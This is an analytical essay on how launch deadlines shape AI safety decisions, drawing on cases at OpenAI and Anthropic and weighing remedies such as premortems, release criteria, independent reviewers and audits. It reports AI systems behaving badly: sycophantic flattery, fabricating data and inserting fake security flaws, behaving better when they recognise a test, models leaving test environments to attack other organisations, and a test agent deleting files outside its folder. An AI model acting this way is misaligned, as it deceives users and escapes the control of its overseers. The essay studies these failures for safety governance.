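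These accounts conflict less than they seem to. One person thought the process had failed, the other thought the tests had been completed, and neither called the model dangerous. The Post reported that employees had expected the model to pass, which matters because people who are already confident need less evidence than people with doubts.

Suppose a thorough test catches 90% of dangerous models, a hurried one catches 60%, and safe models always pass. Let *q* be the probability that the team gives to the model being dangerous before the test, and *d* the fraction of dangerous models that the test catches. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

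*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*]

| Probability of danger before the test | After passing a thorough test | After passing a hurried test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

A team that accepts a risk of up to 1% will find the hurried test adequate if it estimated the risk at 2% before testing, but not if it estimated 5%. Two testers could therefore agree about everything that happened during the week and still disagree about whether the testing was adequate. Their initial estimates might come from long experience with similar models, or from the optimism that can follow a decision to launch.

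The preparedness team planned for the shortage of time. In the weeks before the launch, it rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, company leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback plan removed much of the temptation to gamble, because OpenAI could respond to a bad result and still launch something on time. In the earlier example of the team with an unexplained test result, skipping the repeat test looked attractive only when repeating it meant missing the due date. But the plan helped only if somebody recognized a result as alarming, and OpenAI's team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

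For the schedule, "understood and accepted" fits best, because the team knew the week would be tight and went ahead. No public evidence shows that anyone explained away or hid a specific danger in the model, so the team may have been right that it was safe to release. We can't rule out a danger that nobody noticed, because the people interviewed wouldn't have known about it either.

Two former employees made broader criticisms under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark is evidence of an earlier pattern, not of what happened that week.

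### Testing cut to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models to days. Johannes Heidecke replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", in effect claiming that the shorter tests were adequate. That may be true, and OpenAI could support it by giving the same model a short review and a long one, then publishing what only the long one found.

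The same month, critics objected to a clause in OpenAI's updated framework that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival, according to Fortune (2025). Automation could let a company test for less time and still find the same dangers, while competition could lead it to test less and accept more danger. The reports about shorter tests don't identify a warning that testers missed or dismissed, so we can't tell which of the four routes, if any, applies.

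### The flattering update

Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and explained its reasoning in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

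Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. An A/B test also looked good. In it, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that round of testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and OpenAI's release process included no test for it.

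The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before a release, and notes that it can be hard to tell what is wrong with a model that seems odd. If a company runs 200 checks on a sound model and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, it can expect four false alarms, so a company that stopped for every vague complaint might never release anything.

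But the decision makers should have asked what each check could detect. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a good result told OpenAI almost nothing about flattery. The A/B test was worse than uninformative, because people tend to enjoy flattery. Suppose the testers' unease implied a 10% chance that the update was too flattering. If users would like a flattering version 90% of the time and a sound version 80% of the time, a favourable result raises that chance slightly:

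(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 11%

OpenAI instead treated the users' approval as a reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

"Explained away" is the closest of the four routes. The testers noticed something, and the decision-makers heard the concern but set it aside without finding out what it was. Their misjudgment seems sincere, although the evidence comes from an account the company wrote after the update failed.

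OpenAI did not mention a deadline as a cause. People can evidently misjudge their tests even when they aren't short of time. A later launch date might have helped if someone had used the extra weeks to investigate why the model felt wrong, but might not have if the company had just repeated the same tests.

### Repairing the tests in a hurry

Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model used this way could interfere with the tests meant to reveal any harmful aims it had.

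Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence behind it may have come from software that the model had helped repair. But Anthropic had other evidence, including trial use by its own staff, studies of the model's internal workings and assessments by outside testers.

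The company expects the problem to grow. It wrote that if development schedules stay compressed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". This describes how its own staff could come to trust inadequate tests in good faith.

Some tests had also become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one set of hacking tasks, and Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress in that area. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's work if it scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with the tools available or expected soon, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

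When test results are no longer clear, people have to use their judgment, and a deadline can influence them more easily. The night before a launch, they can adjust their impression of whether a model could replace a colleague much more easily than they can reinterpret a score of 40% against a limit of 50%, and they may do so without meaning to.

Anthropic took some precautions. It tested several versions during training and assessed dangerous abilities by the highest scores any of them reached. A separate team criticized the findings. The company also wrote a sabotage risk report meant to meet the standard for more capable models, so that less would depend on its own difficult judgment. Outsiders could read that report only after the launch.

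"Understood and accepted" fits the use of the model on its own tests well. Anthropic described the risk, explained why it thought the risk was small, and released the model. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic estimated the risk correctly, but they can see that Anthropic considered it.

An AI agent might itself neglect safety when time is short. Anthropic tests for this by placing a model in the middle of a task, under time pressure, with nobody to ask for help and a problem that is hard to solve without side effects. The model fails if it takes destructive steps without permission or gives up before looking for a safe solution. Another model simulates the consequences, so nothing real is damaged. Because the test combines a deadline with other difficulties, testers would have to give the model the same task with and without time pressure to find out whether the deadline caused a failure.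 Claude Opus 4.7 also stated during this evaluation that it was being tested, so its behaviour may not show how it would act in real work.

### The questions Anthropic left open

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. A blog post from the same day, *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), describes an unusual part of the model's system card. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had decided not to release generally, whether a near-final draft of the card's alignment section misrepresented or omitted any important concerns. It gave Mythos the draft and access to relevant internal discussions.

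The review Mythos generated called the draft "a fair summary". It also noted that staff had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure" and would have liked more time to resolve some open questions. Staff had also used the model less inside the company than some earlier ones, so there was less evidence of how it behaved in practice. Anthropic printed the review in full and broadly agreed with it, according to allthings.how.

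One open question concerned honesty. Researchers can identify and suppress patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.7, deception increased slightly more than it had in earlier models. In some conversations the model made up data or claimed to be human. In another it failed to find security flaws in some code and inserted fake ones. Anthropic considered the overall effect modest but found the results "moderately concerning", because they suggested that some of the model's honesty might depend on circumstances that resemble a test.

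If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, good results throughout the safety review partly reflect how realistic the tests were. Running the same tests again wouldn't explain those results, but a team with more time to study them might be able to.

The Mythos review also found that some summary points in the draft were "milder" than the detailed sections or the wording that researchers had used while working. An executive who read only the summary could have been more reassured than the researchers were, although the document still contained the fuller account.

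An AI model's review is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic trained the model, chose its questions and supplied the documents, and the model could have misread staff messages. This review is more persuasive because Anthropic broadly agreed with it and because it drew on what staff had written before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

"Understood and accepted" is again the closest fit, because the authors knew they had not fully explained an important result and Anthropic went ahead. The staff's wish for more time doesn't show whether they thought the remaining risk was small, or thought it was uncomfortably large and lost the argument.

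### A release date in answer to a warning

The most direct evidence linking a release date to a safety decision comes from emails that the New York Times described in September 2026. According to Business Standard's version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees told executives they were worried that the newest models weren't being monitored adequately during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

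The Times viewed messages containing the warning, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the workers, who were not authorized to speak publicly. Months later, OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations.

According to the AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on the problems people reported. This general answer doesn't explain why the executives mentioned the release date.

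The two employees plainly did not believe the monitoring was adequate. The executives' beliefs are less clear, because a release date explains why they hurried but not how much danger they saw. Either Ana, who underestimated the danger in the earlier example, or Ben, who accepted it, could have sent the same reply.

"Understood and accepted" still fits best. The warning had reached the executives, and according to the Times, they cited the schedule in reply and did not dispute the warning. "Explained away" would fit better if they privately thought the employees were exaggerating. An email in which an executive estimated the chance of an incident would help settle the question. The published accounts don't show that the executives hid the warning from OpenAI's board.

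The employees wrote the emails before the attacks, so hindsight can't have influenced what they wrote, but it could have influenced which emails became public. Employees of a large company probably send many warnings, and those that come true are more likely to reach a newspaper. The attacks also don't prove that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented them.

Unlike in the drug and car examples, the danger to outsiders in this case arose during the tests, so a company that rushed its testing could harm people even if it later decided not to release the model.

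Some of OpenAI's other security problems seem unrelated to a launch deadline. Independent researchers told the Times they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. If their account is right, OpenAI may have given security a low priority in general, and the deadline may have been only one reason executives did not act on the emails.

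凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models left their test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. These disclosures make it less likely that the problem is unique to OpenAI's managers. They don't show that a launch date contributed, because a company can fail to contain a model at any point in its development.

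### Well-meaning people in a company that sprints

David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article about the essay, reports that Robinson had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. Few people would know more about how the company decides its safety work is sufficient.

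Robinson wrote that colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without reaching the necessary level of care, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. Robinson added that this pace left few opportunities to consider major changes.

That last point suggests how a sincere misjudgment could persist. A team that goes straight from one release to the next can repair a particular test but has no time to ask whether it is running the right tests. Each review then looks reasonable compared with the previous one. The team may never compare its work with what a careful outsider would demand, and Robinson could not recall a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

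Robinson's main objection was to OpenAI's reliance on fixing problems as they appear. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", the essay argues, and the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A simple calculation shows how that could happen without anyone being reckless. If each of 12 releases independently has a hypothetical 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is

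1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

A team could correctly tell its leaders before every launch that the model would probably be fine, and the company would still have almost an even chance of a serious failure over the whole series of launches. Whether a 5% risk is acceptable for one launch depends on how bad the failure would be and how many more launches are coming. Someone who approves one model at a time can easily overlook the later launches.

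Robinson also said that OpenAI's safeguards failed again after the attack on Hugging Face, even though the company had strengthened them. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. If this account is accurate, people had noticed the original problem and tried to fix it, but trusted the fix too much.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

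Robinson's testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because Robinson is named and knew the reviews firsthand. But people satisfied with their employer's safety work seldom resign and write essays about it, and Robinson wrote this essay after the attacks had made the weaknesses obvious. The published passages also describe a general pattern and don't include an estimate of danger made before a particular launch.

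Robinson describes colleagues who mean well but fall short, which is consistent with sincere misjudgment. The description doesn't establish whether they failed to notice problems or explained them away. Some may also have shared Robinson's doubts and stayed to improve the work from inside, knowingly accepting a risk. The safety reports can't establish what they believed either, since one person who oversaw the reports came to believe that the company's care was inadequate.

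### Releases that did not go ahead

A planned release date does not always lead people to see poor results as acceptable. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and how it reported its own actions.

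Some features of this case made the right decision easier. The comparison with the predecessor had a clear result, so nobody had to rely on an impression that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it could cancel the newer model and still have a recent product to sell. A company whose current model was far behind its rivals' would have had more to lose by cancelling.

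Public attention may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. The attacks by OpenAI's models had already set off a debate about AI safety. The New York Times published its story about the ignored warnings the day after OpenAI confirmed the decision, and reporters usually contact a company before they publish. OpenAI may therefore have expected close scrutiny of its next release. If so, the decision would be a poor guide to what the company does without such scrutiny, though it could still have been sincere.

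A comparison with the previous model can also mislead. If that model was already too dangerous, a slightly safer successor may still pass. Over several releases, the team could keep meeting a standard that was too low from the start. Saachi Jain of OpenAI used a broader standard when explaining the decision. Ray quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe whether a model is still inside the company or already with users.

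In April 2026, nine days before it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic had also announced that it would not make another model, Mythos Preview, generally available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the decision to the model's ability to find unknown security flaws in almost any important software. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* puts more emphasis on Anthropic's declining confidence in its own tests. The explanations are compatible, because a company has more reason to worry about unreliable tests when a model could do great damage.

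Anthropic held back one model and, days later, released another whose assessors wanted more time. If schedule pressure simply blinded people to danger, it would be hard to explain both decisions. Anthropic may have judged the two models' risks separately and accepted the smaller risk. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company planned to use Opus 4.7 to test safeguards against cyberattacks. This was a reason to release the less capable model, but the tests would not answer the open question about honesty.

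A developer can also pause work without setting a date to resume it. When OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, it did not say when the run would restart, according to eWeek. Its engineers had no public restart date to miss if the safeguards took longer than expected, though they may have had an internal one.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The shelved model makes this believable, but one cancellation doesn't show how often safety work changes a release date. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing the launch date it planned for each model before testing, the actual date and the reason for any difference. If dates moved only when a model failed a test outright, and never when testers couldn't explain a result, the problems that are easiest to misjudge would still be getting through.

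## What keeps safety judgment sound when the launch date is fixed?

A clear failure can stop a launch, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but an unexplained result is harder to handle because people have to decide what it means as the date approaches. The four views of goals and deadlines suggest different ways to protect that decision. Critics of goal setting would change how the team thinks, while Locke and Latham would give the team a clear safety standard. Researchers who study organizations would give the decision to someone with no stake in the schedule. Defenders of firm dates could keep the dates but spread out the decisions so that fewer fall in the final days.

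### Ten questions about a goal

Ordóñez and colleagues wrote their warning label for managers who are about to set a goal. Shortened, its questions are:

1. Is the goal too specific?
2. Is it too challenging, and what happens if people miss it?
3. Who sets it?
4. Is the time horizon right?
5. How might it affect risk taking?
6. How might it encourage unethical behaviour?
7. Can it suit people's different abilities and still be fair?
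8. How will it affect the organization's culture?
9. Do people already enjoy the work for its own sake?
10. Would a learning goal serve the organization better than a performance goal?

The fifth question is the most useful for a safety review because the critics use it to advise managers to state how much risk is acceptable. If a team writes down a limit such as "1 in 10,000" before testing, it can compare its results with that limit rather than pick one afterwards that the model already meets.

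Once a team has a public launch date, it is too late to ask most of the other questions, and the person answering them may be the executive who chose the date. The critics complained that Locke and Latham's remedies were mostly untested, but they didn't test the label either. They also quoted advice that goals should be fairly easy, only moderately important and not about money, which would rule out most product launches.

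### Imagining that the launch has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a procedure in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Afterward, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

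The exercise lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem rude. In one session, someone who had sat silently through a long meeting pointed out that the team's software would take hours to run on users' laptops. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein asked for comments on the agenda and nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away.

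When students who had already made a decision weighed its pros and cons, they became more committed to it. A premortem might avoid this because the leader tells people to imagine that the launch has failed, so they only have to explain why and don't have to argue against launching.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein, however, cites the experiment as showing that imagining this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons.

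Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compares the quality of the risks found through premortems and through ordinary brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams, with 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario.

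*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) reports the test that comes closest to a tight schedule. In it, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with time limits. Half used a premortem and half a standard military method. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less on their plans, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This suggests that a hurried team has time for a premortem, but the sample was small and the cadets were planning a task rather than judging a finished product.

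Premortems also tend to make people less confident. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for a flu outbreak. Their confidence fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing pros and cons. But once the students had thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A launch team that lists possible failures and writes a precaution beside each could similarly leave the meeting reassured.

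Teams may also list risks without acting on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) report that teams designing video games each listed about 18 reasons for failure and nearly 17 remedies. Although excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, few teams simplified their games.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found a similar gap between thinking and acting. In four experiments, 2,345 people predicted sports results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less overconfident, especially compared with imagining success, but it didn't change what they did to improve their results. They also more often blamed the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. A launch team might likewise blame an imagined disaster on unusually skilled hackers rather than on its own failure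 to reread a log.

Exercises like the premortem do not always reduce overconfidence. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce an earlier finding that students became less overconfident before an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. Lower confidence also helps only a team that was too confident to begin with. A premortem can bring out doubts with little effort, but someone still has to investigate them.

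### Recognizing when luck prevented harm

People tend to count a near miss as a success, so an organization could remind them to ask what prevented the harm. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues studied anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organization emphasized safety more and when a project had more at stake. In laboratory experiments, both conditions also made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

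The laboratory results matter because a rise in reports could mean only that people are more willing to write down what they already notice. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) provides further support from three studies, in which subtle messages about accountability, the project's importance and avoiding risk led MBA students, NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically.

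Messages about safety compete with others, like the countdown screen saver at NASA. Praising the company's commitment to safety could backfire, since the engineers who trusted their team's commitment most took the most shortcuts under a deadline. It is probably safer to ask each tester what would have happened if the files had belonged to a customer. These studies measured how people judged near misses, but not whether they then delayed anything.

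### Deciding in advance how much testing is enough

A team can also write its release criteria before it sees any results, when nobody knows which criteria would delay the launch. It might require ten working days of testing on the finished model and forbid a launch while any destructive action by the model remains unexplained. The ten-day minimum protects time for the slow parts of the review, but it does little good if the team spends that time repeating tests the model has already passed.

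A criterion for known failures can't tell a team how many unknown ones remain. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose a rule for this. It builds on a method that scientists use to estimate how many animal species they haven't yet seen. If a naturalist keeps finding species that turn up only once, there are probably many more to find. The classic estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new is

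number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

If a team runs 400 sessions and sees 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure is about 12/400, or 3%.

A team that checks this figure every day and stops as soon as it looks good may simply have had a lucky day. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. With ten independent checks, the chance that at least one clears it is

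1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, which remains valid however often the developer checks the results. The developer chooses in advance the highest chance it will accept and how sure it wants to be of not stopping too early. It can then stop testing once the limit falls below the chosen level.

A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, which contained 538 identified kinds of failure. With an acceptable chance of 10%, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average when every session had a reliable label. When a cheaper AI grader did most of the labelling, it needed 8,943 sessions but only 896 reliable labels. This could suit a hurried team, because running more sessions is easy and careful labelling is slow.

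However, 10% is a loose standard, because one session in ten could still produce a kind of failure nobody had seen. The rule also doesn't guarantee an answer by the launch date, since testing may have to continue for a very long time if the true chance of a new kind of failure is only slightly below the acceptable level. And the method gives every failure the same weight, whether it is catastrophic or minor.

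Deadline pressure can also affect which failures testers label as new. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. A tester in a hurry could instead file a strange deletion under "environment problems", a category the team already knows. The estimated danger would then fall because the tester had misclassified the failure.

### Who can waive the standard?

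A written standard has little effect if the people who want to launch can easily set it aside. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the launch can decide that the model doesn't need the safeguards the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

A company should be able to revise its safety standard, or it would have to keep using tests that no longer measure the danger. eWeek reports that OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. But a change is suspicious when it comes late and removes a requirement that the current model has just failed. This makes OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals hard to judge, since a rival could release a model the week before OpenAI's own launch.

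Changes to a safety standard are easier to challenge when they are published. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 applies to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the most computationally demanding models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that these companies must publish a safety framework from 2028. They must also publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days of making the change. A developer could therefore loosen its standard just before a launch and explain why afterwards.

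A company could adopt a stricter rule that applies tougher requirements immediately but looser ones only to models it has not begun to test. It could still allow exceptions if a named executive writes down, before the launch, how likely and how severe the harm might be and why the risk is acceptable. The executive might still accept too much risk, but would find it harder to dismiss a warning without thought. There seems to be no experiment comparing developers that work this way with those that don't.

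### Giving the decision to someone else

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements and all waivers from them to an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Someone in that position loses nothing if the launch is late, so they have less reason to gamble or to hope that a warning is false. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), some experts likewise warned that an AI company's own assessments before release might be biased towards releasing the model.

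Independence does not guarantee good judgment. NASA's own safety office badly underestimated the chance of losing foam, and an independent authority that relied on the same figures would probably have made the same mistake. Independent reviewers can also face time pressure, as the bunching of FDA approvals before deadlines shows. A safety authority therefore needs direct access to raw results, and its managers shouldn't judge it by how quickly it finishes.

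From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer published, along with other material it reasonably needs. Its report must explain any material departure from the requirements and assess whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

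With this access, an auditor might find a dated estimate of the danger, or an innocent explanation that nobody tested, and so learn whether the team had accepted a risk or explained it away. The bill also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely misjudged its tests would still have to show that its belief was reasonable.

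But the auditor checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. If the framework is weak, the developer can follow it and still release a dangerous model. An annual audit will also usually come too late to affect a particular launch. And although the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings, the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope for another contract next year. Levi and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, small amounts for companies of this size.

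### Spreading decisions out and reviewing some of them twice

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for the rush of drug approvals in December but tested neither. One is a smoothing rule, which would require regulators to spread approvals more evenly over the year. This would address one likely cause of the rush, because regulators approve especially many drugs in December when they have approved few earlier in the year.

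An AI developer could do something similar by limiting how many products its safety staff approve in any two-week period. It could also settle parts of a review early, such as which tests to run. But a rule meant to spread out approvals can create new deadlines. If regulators had to approve a certain number of drugs each month, they might rush at the end of every month, when approvals already cluster.

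The other proposal is a "holding tank", in which regulators would review a second time some of the drugs approved in busy periods before giving final permission. A company could do the same with any release it approved in a hurry, preferably with reviewers who took no part in the first decision.

A second review helps only if the first reviewers remain careful. Suppose the first review catches 80% of dangerous products and the second catches half of the rest, so 10% get through. If the first reviewers relax because they know about the second review and catch only 60%, then 20% get through, the same as with one careful review.

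The schedule also needs room for the holding period. A company could require approval two weeks before launch, but if training finished late, its managers would be tempted to use those two weeks to complete the original tests. Reviewers who know customers are expecting the product may also hesitate to reverse the decision.

Both remedies can keep useful products from people who need them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that hasty approvals might do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious. They reply that regulators should then relax the standard for all drugs, not just for those they approve in December. Likewise, a company that thinks its safety reviews are too strict should change them openly for every product, not only for those still unfinished in the last week before launch.

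### Two weeks left and an unexplained result

Suppose a developer plans to release its file-tidying agent in ten working days. In 400 test runs, the agent has deleted files outside its assigned folder three times. A tester suspects a fault in the test environment. Building a corrected environment and running the test another 400 times would take four days.

The rerun would be informative. If the environment is not to blame and the agent deletes such files in 0.75% of runs (3/400), the chance of seeing at least one deletion in the new runs is

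1 − 0.9925^400 ≈ 95%

Each remedy would make the team do something different.

| Remedy | What the team does | How the problem could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Compares 0.75% with the limit of 1 in 10,000 that it wrote down when it set the date | The team wrote no limit, and now chooses 1% |
| Premortem | Imagines that the agent has wiped a customer's files, and hears from the tester that nobody has repeated the test | The rerun goes on a list and nobody does it |
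| Near-miss reminder | Asks what prevented harm, and realizes that the test folders simply held nothing valuable | The team agrees that this was lucky but changes nothing |
| Release criterion | Starts the rerun at once, because it can't launch with an unexplained deletion | An executive waives the criterion |
| Independent authority | Sends the logs to someone who can refuse the launch | A manager sends only a summary that mentions a "minor environment issue" |
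| Outside audit | Records why it thinks the deletions are harmless, because an auditor may read the explanation | The auditor reads it months after the launch |
| Smoothing | Has time for the rerun, because the company moved another product's sign-off to the following month | The team spends the extra time on new features |
| Holding tank | Can approve the agent, but must wait for other people to review the decision | The second reviewers accept the tester's untested explanation |

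If the rerun is clean, the tester was probably right and the agent can launch on time. If the agent deletes another file, the team has six working days left to find the cause, change the model and repeat the tests, which may not be enough. The release criterion, the independent authority and the holding tank can each stop the launch then, while the other remedies can only make the danger harder to ignore.

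A fallback like the one OpenAI arranged for GPT-4o would make it easier to hold back the new agent. If this developer has an earlier, tested version that doesn't also delete files, it can release that one on the promised day instead.
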